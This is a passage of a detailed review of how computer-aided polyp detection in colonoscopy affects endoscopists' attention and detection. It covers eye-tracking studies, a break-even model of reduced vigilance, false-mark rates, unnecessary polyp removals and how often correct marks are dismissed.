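Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 short colonoscopy clips to 10 novices and 11 experienced endoscopy staff. Everyone watched the clips twice, three weeks apart, once with the boxes from GI Genius and once without, and the order varied between participants. Seventeen clips contained a single polyp. The other twelve contained none, but GI Genius had drawn false boxes in all of them. Participants pressed a button when they saw a polyp and wore glasses that recorded their eye movements.

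The software marked polyps a median of 1.16 seconds after they appeared, while participants working alone took 2.97 seconds. With the software's boxes on the screen, participants' median time barely changed, to 2.90 seconds. Troya and colleagues suggest that they spent the time they could have saved checking each box. The number of polyps participants found did not change either, and novices and experienced staff both found a median of 16 out of 17.

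Participants mistook normal tissue for a polyp in a median of six clips with the software and four without it, and this happened to both novices and experienced staff. Boxes that stayed on the screen for more than a second misled people more often than briefer ones. These mistakes are commission errors, though their only consequence in this experiment was a wrongly pressed button.

Participants' eyes also travelled less with the software, with the median distance falling 6.5%, from 248.86 to 232.68 centimetres. In the clips without a polyp, where participants kept searching throughout, it fell by about 11%, from 368.95 to 329.76 centimetres. The median fell by about 8% among experienced staff and 3% among novices. Troya and colleagues interpret this as reduced effort, with participants presumably waiting for a box to appear, and warn that people who search this way may miss a polyp that the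 software does not mark.

Some of the reduction in eye travel may instead come from participants looking at boxes. The team measured eye travel over whole clips, including the seconds when a box was showing. People keep their eyes fairly still while inspecting a box, and participants spent 44% of the time that false boxes were displayed looking at them. The result therefore does not isolate what participants did while the software was silent.

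An advantage of short clips over live examinations is that the same person can see the same polyp with and without the software. Any consistent difference is therefore probably due to the software. But the participants had no endoscope to steer, so the experiment could not test whether doctors rinse less or look behind fewer folds. More than half the clips contained a polyp, whereas a doctor in a real examination may go for minutes without seeing one. People may also pay attention differently during a few seconds in a laboratory than at the end of a long list of patients.

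The unchanged number of polyps found is also weak reassurance, because Troya and colleagues report no polyp that GI Genius missed. A participant who had stopped searching could still have found nearly every polyp by waiting for the boxes. To show whether waiting leads to missed polyps, the experiment would have needed polyps that GI Genius never boxed.

### Does less eye movement mean a worse search?

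Endoscopists don't necessarily look less carefully when the AI is silent. Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, tracked the eyes of five experienced endoscopists during 158 live colonoscopies. The endoscopists' gaze moved more slowly in examinations that found an adenoma, averaging 29.9 pixels every 30 milliseconds, compared with 33.3 pixels in those that found none. The team excluded time spent examining and removing polyps, so the difference isn't just the effect of staring at a lesion.

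The comparison is between different patients, so it doesn't establish that slow eye movements cause detection. The examinations in which endoscopists found adenomas lasted about a minute longer and included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. An endoscopist who has just found one adenoma may also slow down for the rest of the examination. Still, the finding makes it hard to treat the shorter eye travel in Würzburg as proof of a poorer search, because an endoscopist whose eyes move less could be searching carefully or waiting for the AI to mark a lesion.

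Where endoscopists look may matter more than how far their gaze travels. Ishibashi and colleagues divided the screen into a grid and found that endoscopists spent 13.7% of their time looking at the bottom row in examinations that found an adenoma and 9.6% in those that did not. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes the randomised EYE-SIGHT trial, in which 400 patients at four institutions had either an ordinary colonoscopy or one in which feedback from an eye tracker guided the endoscopist's gaze towards the edges of the screen. The ADR was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without, a larger difference than most trials of CADe have produced.

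If boxes kept a doctor's eyes near the middle of the screen, the harm could be considerable. Troya and colleagues illustrate the change in gaze with maps of where people looked, but the maps show only one novice and one experienced participant watching one clip. That is too little evidence to conclude that participants generally neglected the edges.

### Gaze in live examinations

In *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined a clip experiment with recordings from real patients in Shanghai. In the experiment, three senior and two novice endoscopists watched 60 clips of about 30 seconds each, first without software and two weeks later with boxes from a system called EndoAdd. With the boxes, their gaze reached the lesion in 99.0% of viewings, compared with 98.0% without them, and arrived about 0.15 seconds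 sooner. Because everyone watched without the boxes first, familiarity with the clips could explain the small gain in speed.

In the live part, nine senior endoscopists worked in front of an eye tracker mounted under the monitor. During 42 colonoscopies, the software drew 817 false marks. The endoscopists looked towards 65% of them, typically for 1.1 seconds, even though half the marks disappeared within 0.27 seconds. That is about 13 diversions per colonoscopy. At 1.1 seconds each, they would take up roughly 14 seconds of a seven-minute withdrawal, or about 3%.

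This is a small amount of time, and the marks may account for only part of it. Endoscopists' eyes are always moving, so some movements towards the marked spot would have happened without a mark. Luo and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and they recorded no live examinations with the software off. But a second of diverted attention matters more if a subtle lesion is crossing another part of the screen.

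EndoAdd marked every lesion in this study, 41 in the clips and 60 in the live examinations. The results therefore show how doctors respond to marks, but not how well they search when a lesion is unmarked. In the live examinations, the endoscopist's gaze settled on only 52 of the 60 lesions despite the boxes. The endoscopist may still have noticed the other eight, since people can notice things without looking straight at them.

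Other researchers have made the live comparison that the Shanghai recordings lack. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Ito and colleagues on CADe's effect on how far endoscopists shift their gaze. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* is a registered, completed observational study of the same kind with 52 patients.

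*Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, based on observation and interviews, describes physicians who routinely switch the system on and follow its markers with their eyes. The interviewees did not expect this to make them redundant, because somebody still has to steer the endoscope, smooth out the bowel wall and flush away residue. The study does not measure how many doctors work this way or what they miss.

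### Which lesions the software leaves unmarked

Looking less carefully does no harm if the software marks every lesion, and current systems come close to that for ordinary polyps. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* found that six versions or settings of CADe had sensitivities between 84.9% and 98.7%, with an average of 93.6%. Five endoscopists had sensitivities between 65.3% and 81.9%, with an average of 74.7%.

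*Clinical consequences of computer-aided colorectal polyp detection* reports a trial in 946 patients in which the endoscopists could not see the software's output. A second observer watched it and asked for another look when the software marked something the endoscopist had passed over. The endoscopists found 96.0% of the 2,141 polyps by themselves, and the software marked 94.6%. The endoscopists' figure is high partly because the total includes only polyps that they or the software detected.

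The unaided endoscopists missed 86 polyps that the software caught. The percentages also imply that the software missed about 116 polyps that the endoscopists found. These 116 are the polyps a doctor could miss by searching less carefully. The endoscopists could not see any boxes, so they had no reason to relax. It is unknown how many of the 116 they would have found if they had been watching for boxes.

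Flat and serrated lesions are the main concern. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which CADe did not significantly improve detection of sessile serrated lesions overall. Mucus often covers these lesions, making them even harder to see. The meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues was more favourable, finding a 21% relative increase in the share of patients in whom one was detected. But *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* notes that the gain was only about 0.02 serrated lesions per colonoscopy, or one extra in every 50 examinations, and the confidence interval included zero.

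*Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* ran several products on the same examinations. The second version of GI Genius never marked a flat serrated lesion in the right side of the bowel, although it was visible for more than ten seconds. If the endoscopist had missed it too, the patient's next examination would have come seven years late under German and American guidelines. The first version did mark that lesion, although it detected polyps in only 51% of the frames that contained one, compared with 68% for the second version. A doctor who has learned what one version tends to miss therefore can't assume that the next version misses the same things.

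Software can still detect serrated lesions. In *Computer aided detection for laterally spreading tumors and sessile serrated adenomas*, EndoScreener marked all 42 serrated lesions at some point and detected them in 84.1% of frames, or 80.3% for lesions of 5 millimetres or less. Both rates are somewhat below the 92% it achieved for polyps in general. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also describes fairly consistent evidence that CADe increases detection of flat adenomas, so flatness alone does not prevent CADe from detecting a lesion.

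Campion and colleagues warn that a network trained on overly idealised images may perform poorly on lesions that don't match the textbook description. This could plausibly happen in chronically inflamed bowel, because precancerous tissue there can be flat and the tissue around it already looks abnormal.

### How large a lapse would cancel the benefit?

A simple model helps here. Take a lesion that is in view. Let *h* be the chance that the doctor recognises it with no software, and *h′* the chance that the doctor recognises it without help from a mark while the software is running. If the doctor relaxes, *h′* is lower than *h*. Let *s* be the chance that the software marks the lesion and *a* the chance that the doctor accepts a correct mark. The doctor then finds the lesion either unprompted or, failing that, through an accepted mark:

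detection with AI = *h′* + (1 − *h′*)*sa*

Without the software, detection is simply *h*. The two are equal, and the software's benefit is cancelled, when

*h′* = (*h* − *sa*) / (1 − *sa*)

The inputs below are illustrative. For an ordinary polyp, the doctor's unaided recognition is 0.75, close to the average in the benchmarking study. The software marks 95% of such polyps and the doctor accepts 90% of correct marks, so *sa* is 0.855. For a subtle lesion, unaided recognition is 0.60, the software marks 40% and the doctor accepts 70% of those marks, so *sa* is 0.28. The last row is for an exceptionally good doctor examining an ordinary polyp.

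| Lesion and doctor | *h* | *sa* | Detection with AI if the doctor stays as careful | Value of *h′* that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary polyp, average doctor | 0.75 | 0.855 | 0.96 | None |
| Subtle lesion, average doctor | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary polyp, excellent doctor | 0.96 | 0.855 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

When an average doctor looks for ordinary polyps, no lapse in recognition is large enough to do net harm. Even a doctor who recognised nothing unprompted and only responded to the software's boxes would find 85.5% of these polyps, more than the 75% found without software. For subtle lesions, the software's benefit disappears if recognition drops from 0.60 to 0.44. A lapse of that size would be easy to overlook in a trial, because most polyps in any trial are ordinary and the software would be improving their detection at the same time.

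The excellent doctor has little to gain from the software and can lose more. If that doctor's recognition of ordinary polyps fell from 0.96 to 0.60, detection with AI would be 0.94, slightly lower than without it. The average doctor's recognition could fall by the same amount, and that doctor would still detect more polyps with AI than without it.

The model so far covers only lesions in view. A doctor who relies on the software may also withdraw the endoscope faster, rinse less or skip the far side of a fold, and the software can't compensate for any of that. Suppose the doctor normally brings 90% of ordinary polyps into view and, without AI, recognizes 75% of those. The doctor then finds 0.90 × 0.75, or about 67%, of all ordinary polyps. With AI, and no change in the doctor's own recognition, the doctor finds 96% of those in view. But if the doctor brings only 70% into view, the overall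 share found is 0.70 × 0.96, which is again about 67%. Careless handling of the endoscope can therefore cancel the AI's benefit even for ordinary polyps, where careless looking alone can't.

Faster withdrawal also reduces *s* itself. In the comparison of systems, the first version of GI Genius marked every polyp but detected polyps in only half the frames, so it relied on having several chances to detect each one. Withdrawing faster gives it fewer chances.

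### When the same lesions are hard for both

The model treats the software's misses as independent of the doctor's for a given kind of lesion. There is some evidence against this. In a study by Troya and colleagues, four of the five polyps that GI Genius took longest to mark were also among the five that participants took longest to find unaided. If the two rankings of the 17 polyps were unrelated, an overlap of four or more would happen only about 1% of the time. But the clips may partly explain the overlap. Timing started when a polyp first appeared, so a polyp that was distant or half hidden at first would have taken both the software and the participants longer to detect.

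*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* lists flat, right-sided and serrated lesions among those that endoscopists miss more often. The serrated lesion that GI Genius missed was also flat and right-sided. In the same comparison, one setting of another product, Endo-AID, missed a flat polyp that was visible for less than a second, and the endoscopist had missed it too.

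The software is less useful as a second observer when it misses the same lesions as the doctor. The benefit to patients depends on how often it marks lesions the doctor would otherwise miss, and this rate can be much lower than its overall sensitivity. Suppose the doctor misses 25 of 100 polyps and the software misses 5. If the misses are independent, the software will mark about 24 of the 25 that the doctor misses. If the software's 5 misses are all among those 25, it will mark only 20, and trusting its boxes more will not help the doctor find the other 5.

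Polyps that both the doctor and the software miss also make the software look safer than it is. In the trial with 946 patients, the two together found 2,141 polyps. If their misses were independent, a standard calculation based on the overlap in their findings suggests that both missed only about 5. If they tended to miss the same polyps, the number could be many times larger, and the trial could not count them.

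Shared blind spots make a relaxed search somewhat less dangerous. When the software does not mark a lesion that the doctor would never have recognised anyway, the doctor's inattention makes no difference. Inattention does harm when it causes the doctor to miss a lesion that the software does not mark but that the doctor could have found with effort. The 116 or so polyps in the blinded trial show that such lesions exist.

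The randomised trial in *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps* allows a rough check of the model. An expert panel determined which polyps were present, and endoscopists found 72.07% of them without CADe and 84.97% with it. With unaided recognition of 0.72 and the inputs for an ordinary polyp, the model predicts 96% with CADe, so the actual gain was about half the predicted gain.

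A lapse in attention can't be the whole explanation, because even a doctor who recognised nothing unprompted would find 85.5% of polyps in the model. A more likely explanation is that the model's inputs are too high. If the doctors searched as carefully as usual, the marks helped them find about 46% of the polyps they would otherwise have missed, not the 85.5% that the model assumes. The software may have been worse at detecting those polyps, or doctors may have dismissed many correct marks. A modest lapse in attention could also have contributed, and total detection figures are not enough to separate these causes.

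### Signs of a lapse in patients

Under the model, a doctor who ignores all the software's marks but searches as usual will do as well as a doctor without the software. Ignoring the marks therefore cannot alone explain a detection rate below the unaided rate. The doctor may also have searched less carefully or been distracted by false marks, for example.

*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at the University of Montreal's hospital by their order in the endoscopist's day. In the first three examinations, the ADR was 49.9% with CADe and 39.4% without. From the fourth examination onwards, it was 39.9% with CADe and 40.9% without. The benefit had disappeared by then, but detection was not clearly worse than without CADe. This would fit doctors tiring of the alerts and ignoring them, but still searching normally. It is weaker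 evidence for complacency, although the confidence interval for the later examinations with CADe (33.8% to 46.3%) does not rule out some decline in detection.

*Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy among Veterans* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which endoscopists with high ADRs found fewer adenomas per colonoscopy and had a lower ADR when they used CADe. The model leaves this group the least margin, and if the fall below their unaided rate is real, ignored marks cannot explain it. But the trial measured outcomes, not attention. Most randomised trials, including some with skilled endoscopists, had results in the opposite direction, so it would be rash to conclude from this one that the software made good doctors careless.

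This suspicion also affects the interpretation of tandem trials. According to MDedge's *AI based CADe outperforms high definition white light colonoscopy*, researchers in one such trial acknowledged that endoscopists who took part throughout might have become over-reliant on the system. The researchers could not say whether this would make the software look better or worse than it is.

### Testing silence directly

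The most informative experiment would include deliberate silent failures. Researchers could take clips in which the software correctly marks a polyp, delete the mark from a few of them, and show the full set to endoscopists who believe the system is working normally. Other endoscopists would watch the same clips without the software. Both groups would see identical images in the clips with deleted marks, so any difference in detection there would come from believing that the software was working. The deletions would have to be rare, because participants who noticed several failures would stop trusting the system.

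The flight simulation that Skitka and colleagues ran for NASA included this condition, but the Würzburg and Shanghai experiments did not. In the model's terms, the students' recognition of the unannounced events was 0.97 without a monitor and 0.59 with one. If endoscopists' ability to recognise a subtle lesion fell by the same proportion, *h′* would drop from 0.60 to about 0.37, below the break-even point of 0.44.

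There is no good reason to expect the same proportion in endoscopy. The students had little at stake and lacked years of practice at the task. An endoscopist also has to keep looking at the screen to steer, whereas a student with a monitor could ignore a gauge completely.

Evidence from other branches of medicine is closer in subject but often concerns a different kind of error. Campion and colleagues cite studies of mammography and of tissue under the microscope in which clinicians relied too heavily on AI that had wrongly labelled cancers as benign. Those clinicians were looking at something the AI had explicitly classified. When CADe is silent, the doctor receives no such classification and may not notice the silence at all. People who accept a false reassurance may not be as inclined to stop searching when given none. A radiologist can also re-examine a mammogram, while an endoscopist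 who has moved past a fold may never see that stretch of bowel again.

### Capsule endoscopy

Reliance on the AI's silence can be total in capsule endoscopy. The patient swallows a small camera that photographs the bowel, and a reader looks at the pictures afterwards. Software can select which frames the reader sees. If the reader looks only at those frames, they cannot find a lesion that appears solely in the discarded ones, however attentive they are. In colonoscopy, an unmarked polyp is still on the screen, where an attentive doctor may recognise it.

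In the model, *h′* is then zero and detection is *sa*, where *s* is the chance that the software selects at least one frame showing the lesion and *a* is the chance that the reader recognises it there. With the illustrative inputs from colonoscopy, detection would be 85.5% for an ordinary lesion, compared with 75% unaided, and 28% for a subtle one, compared with 60% unaided. These figures do not describe any real capsule system, but they illustrate why, when software selects the frames a person sees, its sensitivity for each kind of lesion matters as well as its overall sensitivity.

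Capsule recordings have an advantage for research because the discarded frames can stay on file. A second reader can then review the complete recording and count the lesions that the selection left out.

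## What happens when the AI marks normal tissue?

CADe also draws boxes around normal tissue, often more than 20 times in a single colonoscopy. Endoscopists dismiss nearly all of these boxes at a glance. The harm therefore depends on how much time and attention these glances take, and on how often a false mark leads endoscopists to remove tissue unnecessarily.

### What sets off a false mark

In 40 recorded examinations, the bowel wall caused 88% of the AI's false marks and the bowel's contents caused the other 12% (Anderloni and colleagues, 2020, *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*). Two experts sorted the marks using a classification agreed on by four expert endoscopists, which groups false marks by their cause and by the extra time the endoscopist spends on them.

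A fold in the bowel wall can look rounded, like a polyp, when seen end-on, and the wall wrinkles more when the bowel contains too little air. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, photographed polyp-free stretches of bowel when fully inflated and again after letting air out. The detection system EndoScreener drew a box around normal tissue in about 4% of the pictures of inflated bowel and 22% of those taken after air was let out.

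False marks are also more common when the bowel is less clean. Holzwanger, Bilal and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking definitions of false-positive alerts during computer-aided polyp detection in colonoscopy*, ran EndoScreener on recordings of 62 colonoscopies from Costa Rica. It drew an average of 36.5 false marks when the bowel was only fairly or poorly clean, and 23.7 when it was cleaner. Bubbles and stool caused some of these. Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, list rarer triggers, including the valve between the small and large bowel, inflamed or bleeding spots, round drug capsules, suction marks on the lining, and places where the endoscopist has just removed a polyp.

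The number of false marks also depends on the threshold. In one system that Hsieh and colleagues describe, raising the threshold from 10% to 30% cut false detections from 7.8% to 2.7% of frames, but sensitivity fell from 94% to 88%. *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* reports a similar trade-off for the two settings of Endo-AID. One setting produced false boxes in 2.52% of frames and detected polyps in 66% of the frames that contained them, compared with 0.63% and 53% for the other.

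### Why the counts range from 26 per examination to almost none

In the Costa Rican recordings, EndoScreener drew 1,635 false marks, or about 26 per colonoscopy. Of these, 1,498 disappeared within half a second and only three lasted two seconds or more. The reported rate therefore depends on how long a mark must last to be counted. If researchers counted only marks lasting at least two seconds, the rate would fall to about one in every 20 colonoscopies.

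Holzwanger and colleagues recommend the two-second rule because it gives the endoscopist time to rinse away a bubble or flatten a fold with air. The rule is reasonable for judging the software's accuracy but measures distraction poorly, because endoscopists in the Shanghai recordings often looked towards marks that lasted only a fraction of a second.

Published counts of false marks differ widely, and differences in definition probably explain much of the gap. Hsieh and colleagues found that trials of CADe reported between 0.07 and 0.2 false marks per colonoscopy, while studies designed to count them on video reported 26 or 27. One trial, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps*, reported 52 false marks, or 0.35 per examination. Stool caused 29 of them and folds 10, whereas folds caused 92% of those in a study in Costa Rica. The trial may have left out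 the brief marks that folds tend to cause. Its total also includes marks on ulcers, a cyst and growths beneath the lining, which are abnormal tissue but not polyps.

Some systems may draw fewer false boxes. *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* reports 809 in 623 examinations, or 1.3 per examination. Nearly two-thirds of these took none of the endoscopist's time, so the count evidently included trivial marks.

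Most counts of false marks also rely on a person's judgement that no polyp was there, without a tissue sample to confirm it. Lei and colleagues point out that a sceptical endoscopist may dismiss a box without looking closely. If the box was correct, the polyp is missed and the box is counted as a false mark.

### From a glance to a longer examination

Anderloni and colleagues found an average of 27.3 false marks per examination. Only 1.6 of these made the endoscopist stop for a closer look, for an average of 4.8 seconds each, or about 8 seconds in total (1% of the withdrawal time). A follow-up, *Comparing the number and relevance of false activations* (2022), applied the same classification to two commercial systems and found similar averages of 25.5 and 25.7 false marks per colonoscopy, of which 1.6 and 1.8 needed a closer look.

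According to ACP Gastroenterology (2023), inspection took 0.47 minutes (28 seconds) longer with CADe in the 2023 meta-analysis of 21 trials. That is more than three times the delay that Anderloni and colleagues attribute to false marks. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, by Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, found a similar increase of 0.53 minutes in total withdrawal time, though removing the additional polyps may account for part of this.

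Withdrawal time does not increase in every study. In the Taiwanese trial by Hsu and colleagues, withdrawal took 9.1 minutes with CADe and 8.3 without, but Rath and colleagues report medians of 9.2 and 9.0 minutes. The Veterans study found no significant change among more than 13,000 colonoscopies with recorded times, according to GI & Hepatology News.

False marks are unlikely to explain all of the extra time where it occurs. Endoscopists also pause over correct marks, and those who know they are testing a new device may search for longer. Hsieh and colleagues are less reassured because, in the recordings that Anderloni and colleagues analysed, withdrawal time correlated moderately with the number of false marks (*r* = 0.5). But longer withdrawals could themselves produce more false marks. The software drew 2.4 false marks per minute, so an endoscopist who takes an extra minute for any reason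 will see two or three more.

Endoscopists without software also stop to check folds and bubbles. Lei and colleagues asked seven experienced endoscopists to label anything suspicious in the same photographs that EndoScreener analysed. The endoscopists correctly left 85.4% of the polyp-free photographs unlabelled, and EndoScreener 86.6%. In the well-inflated photographs, the endoscopists made more false labels than the software did. When Lei and colleagues counted only the labels the endoscopists felt sure about, false labels almost disappeared, but sensitivity fell from 88% to 75%.

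Some false marks therefore probably fall on spots that a careful doctor would have checked anyway. The experiment can't show how many, because the endoscopists had up to a minute for each still image and couldn't move the camera to settle a doubt. In a live examination, they might resolve most of their own suspicions without noticing, whereas they have to respond to a box whenever it appears.

### Two versions of the same software

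If false marks gradually reduce attention, endoscopists should find fewer adenomas with a system that produces many false marks than with an equally sensitive one that produces few. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, tested this at a screening centre in Seoul. Eight experienced endoscopists examined 3,047 people using either no software, an early prototype of the ENAD system, or its later commercial version.

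The prototype and the later version both marked all 80 polyps in test videos, and they detected polyps in almost the same share of frames (86.4% and 87.1%). But the prototype drew 3.28 false marks per minute and the later version drew 1.24, which would come to about 25 and 9 false marks over an average inspection.

| Result | No software | Prototype (more false marks) | Later version (fewer false marks) |
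|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Average inspection time | 7.1 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| Harmless lesions per colonoscopy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Patients with only harmless tissue removed, as a share of all who had a removal | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

Only the later version clearly improved detection. Chung and colleagues suggest a "crying wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms make doctors less responsive to real ones. They point to marks lasting between a tenth of a second and one second, which are long enough to attract attention, while an endoscopist may barely notice a shorter flash. The prototype drew 117 of these marks on the test videos, and the later version drew 11. Inspection took equally long with both versions, so if the prototype's additional false marks did harm, they did so by disrupting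 attention rather than by taking up time.

Of the studies done with patients, this one tests distraction most directly, but its results could have other explanations. The researchers did not randomise patients, although the groups were similar in age, sex and bowel cleanliness. Six of the twelve examination rooms had CADe, and the endoscopists knew when it was running but didn't know the hypothesis.

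A harder problem is that the two versions also differed in their training data. The developers trained the later version on images of 8,756 polyps and the prototype on images of 3,121. The later version may therefore have been better at detecting subtle polyps. Both versions marked every polyp in the test, so the test could not reveal such a difference. The similar share of frames is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out, because the test videos may have contained few subtle polyps.

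Results with GI Genius suggest that frequent false marks needn't cancel the benefit. In the direct comparison of commercial systems, its two versions produced false boxes in 2.75% and 3.80% of frames. Chung and colleagues measured a similar rate, 3.2%, for the prototype, though on different videos. Endoscopists still found clearly more adenomas with GI Genius in COLO-DETECT and in the Veterans study, although the gains might have been larger with fewer false marks to distract them.

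Half of the 124 endoscopists who answered the Veterans survey thought the software made too many false marks, although nearly 78% liked using it. Some of the Canadian endoscopists Barkun and colleagues interviewed had switched the software off because of the false marks.

### The removal of harmless tissue

At worst, a false mark can lead the endoscopist to cut out healthy tissue. Pooled trials show that endoscopists remove more non-neoplastic polyps, which are neither cancerous nor precancerous, when they use CADe. In the meta-analysis of 21 trials, they removed 0.52 per colonoscopy with CADe and 0.34 without, according to ACP Gastroenterology. Soleymanjahi and colleagues put the increase at almost two for every ten colonoscopies. Their pooled trials also show about two extra adenomas for every ten colonoscopies, so endoscopists removed roughly one additional non-neoplastic polyp for each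 additional adenoma.

Individual studies disagree about whether there is any increase:

- In four of six early trials that Hsieh and colleagues reviewed, removals of non-neoplastic polyps rose significantly, typically to about twice the number in the control group.
- An Australian study described in *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* found that non-neoplastic polyps rose from 16.6% to 27% of all those removed after the introduction of CADe, but it compared patients with earlier ones.
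- An Italian trial of 1,158 people, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, found no increase in such removals, even though the ADR rose by nearly ten points.
- The Danish trial by Bräuner and colleagues found no significant difference either, and in the Korean study by Ham and colleagues, 17.3% of patients had a non-neoplastic lesion with CADe and 18.4% without.

After adjustment, endoscopists in the Veterans study sampled non-neoplastic tissue about as often at facilities with the devices as at those without. The study's size makes a large increase unlikely in that setting. But these samples were only a proxy for false marks, and the researchers didn't know when the software was on.

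Removal policy might explain some of the conflict. If a trial requires doctors to remove every polyp, better detection will usually mean that more harmless polyps are removed, whereas in ordinary care a doctor can leave a tiny, harmless-looking polyp in place. But this can't be the whole explanation. Endoscopists in the trial by Hsu and colleagues removed every polyp, and the non-neoplastic removal rate was 4.6% with CADe and 4.1% without. Subtracting adenomas from all the polyps found in that trial leaves 0.56 polyps per colonoscopy with CADe and 0.51 without, a much smaller rise than in the pooled trials.

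Chung and colleagues conclude that the prototype led to more needless removals, because 29.2% of patients who had something removed had only harmless tissue removed, compared with 21.3% for the later version. But the number of harmless lesions per colonoscopy was almost the same with both. Patients examined with the later version more often had an adenoma removed too, which kept them out of the "only harmless" group. The figures are therefore weak evidence that more false marks cause more removals.

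Leggett, Plowman and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection multicenter international randomized controlled study*, measured the share of removed lesions that proved clinically significant. They set out to show that the DEEP2 system would not lower this share by more than 10 percentage points. The share was 6 points lower with the software, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 3, so the trial could not rule out a drop of more than 10 points. An earlier trial that Chung and colleagues cite found a drop from 71.7% to 67.4%, which was not statistically significant.

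### Are these removals commission errors?

Most of these removals were probably not commission errors, which require a false mark. Cesare Hassan, who worked on the meta-analysis of 21 trials, told The Hospitalist that most of the unnecessary removals were of small hyperplastic polyps. These are real growths, usually harmless when small, so the software is correct to mark them. Removing one may be overtreatment, but the software has not led the doctor to mistake normal bowel for a lesion.

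Better detection would cause some of this overtreatment even without false marks. A doctor who notices more tiny adenomas will also notice more tiny hyperplastic polyps, and often can't be sure which is which before removing them.

The pooled figures also limit how common commission errors can be. The AI makes about 27 false marks per colonoscopy, so even if all 0.18 additional harmless removals per colonoscopy followed a false mark, endoscopists would be acting wrongly on only one false mark in 150. The true proportion is probably much lower, since many of the growths removed were hyperplastic polyps.

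False boxes swayed people's judgement in the Würzburg experiment. But the participants were watching clips, so they couldn't rinse the spot, add air or move closer, as endoscopists do to find out whether a suspicious bump is a fold.

Rare errors could still matter across millions of examinations. Hassan noted that removing any polyp carries some risk of bleeding or perforation, although the risk is low for growths this small. The risk may be greater with less experienced doctors. In the Canadian interviews, early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, even for tiny polyps near the end of the bowel that might not be clinically significant.

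## Why do endoscopists ignore correct marks?

An endoscopist who dismisses 20 or more false boxes in an examination will sometimes dismiss one that surrounds a real polyp. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because when the doctor leaves a lesion in place, the pathologist has no tissue to examine. Only another examination of the same stretch of bowel could show whether the mark was correct.

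### Few direct counts

Researchers can partly answer this question by replaying recordings and checking what the doctor did after each mark. Koh, Ladlad and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time artificial intelligence (AI)-aided endoscopy improves adenoma detection rates*, reviewed 298 colonoscopies at a hospital in Singapore. GI Genius drew 487 marks that stayed on the screen. Endoscopists removed a growth after 250 of them (51.3%), and 171 of those growths were adenomas. Koh and colleagues do not report how many of the other 237 marks were on real lesions.

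The endoscopists could therefore have dismissed few or many adenomas. If a tenth of the 237 marks lay on adenomas, they dismissed about 24 of 195 marked adenomas, or 12%. If a quarter did, they dismissed 26%.

The share of lasting marks followed by a removal also varied by doctor, from 4.0% to 78.6% among the 18 who performed at least five of the examinations. Much of this spread may be chance, since the doctor at 4.0% performed only seven examinations. Among the four doctors who performed more than 30 each, the range was 38.2% to 58.6%. Some of that variation may come from differences between their patients.

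Eye tracking gives another partial answer. In live examinations that Luo and colleagues recorded in Shanghai, the endoscopist's gaze never settled on 8 of the 60 marked lesions (13%). With so few lesions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 24%. Gaze also doesn't show what the endoscopist decided, so this figure doesn't measure how often endoscopists dismiss marks. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 eye-tracking study by Ishibashi and colleagues that addresses the question more directly, on how often endoscopists recognise the sites that AI detects.

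The randomised trial with the expert panel gives a rough upper limit on the share of correct marks that endoscopists dismiss. In that trial, endoscopists using CADe found about 46% of the polyps they would otherwise have missed. If the software marked 95% of those polyps and the endoscopists searched as carefully as usual, they acted on about half of the correct marks and dismissed the rest. The real share of dismissals was probably lower, because software tends to do worse on the polyps that doctors miss.

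Trials that hide the marks from the endoscopist, like the one with 946 patients, can't supply the missing figure for how often endoscopists ignore correct marks.

### Most marks are wrong

Dismissing most marks is reasonable, as a short calculation shows. The software in the Shanghai recordings drew 817 false marks and marked 60 lesions. If each lesion counts as one mark, the chance that any given mark is correct is

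60 / (60 + 817) = 6.8%

or about one in 15. Campion and colleagues cite a ratio as high as 25 false marks to each correct one, which would make it one in 26. A doctor who dismissed every mark without looking would be right more than nine times out of ten.

Many of the correct marks are also on lesions the endoscopist would have recognised unaided. If that was true of 75% of the 60 lesions, only 15 marks, or one in 58, pointed to something the endoscopists would have missed.

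How an endoscopist should respond to a mark depends partly on how long the response takes. An average examination in Shanghai had 21 marks, and glancing at each for 1.1 seconds would take 23 seconds. Hassan, Badalamenti and colleagues measured 4.8 seconds for a closer look in *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy* (2020), so stopping to inspect every mark would take 100 seconds of a seven-minute withdrawal. The risk of missing an adenoma justifies a glance at each mark, but a full inspection of each is hard to justify.

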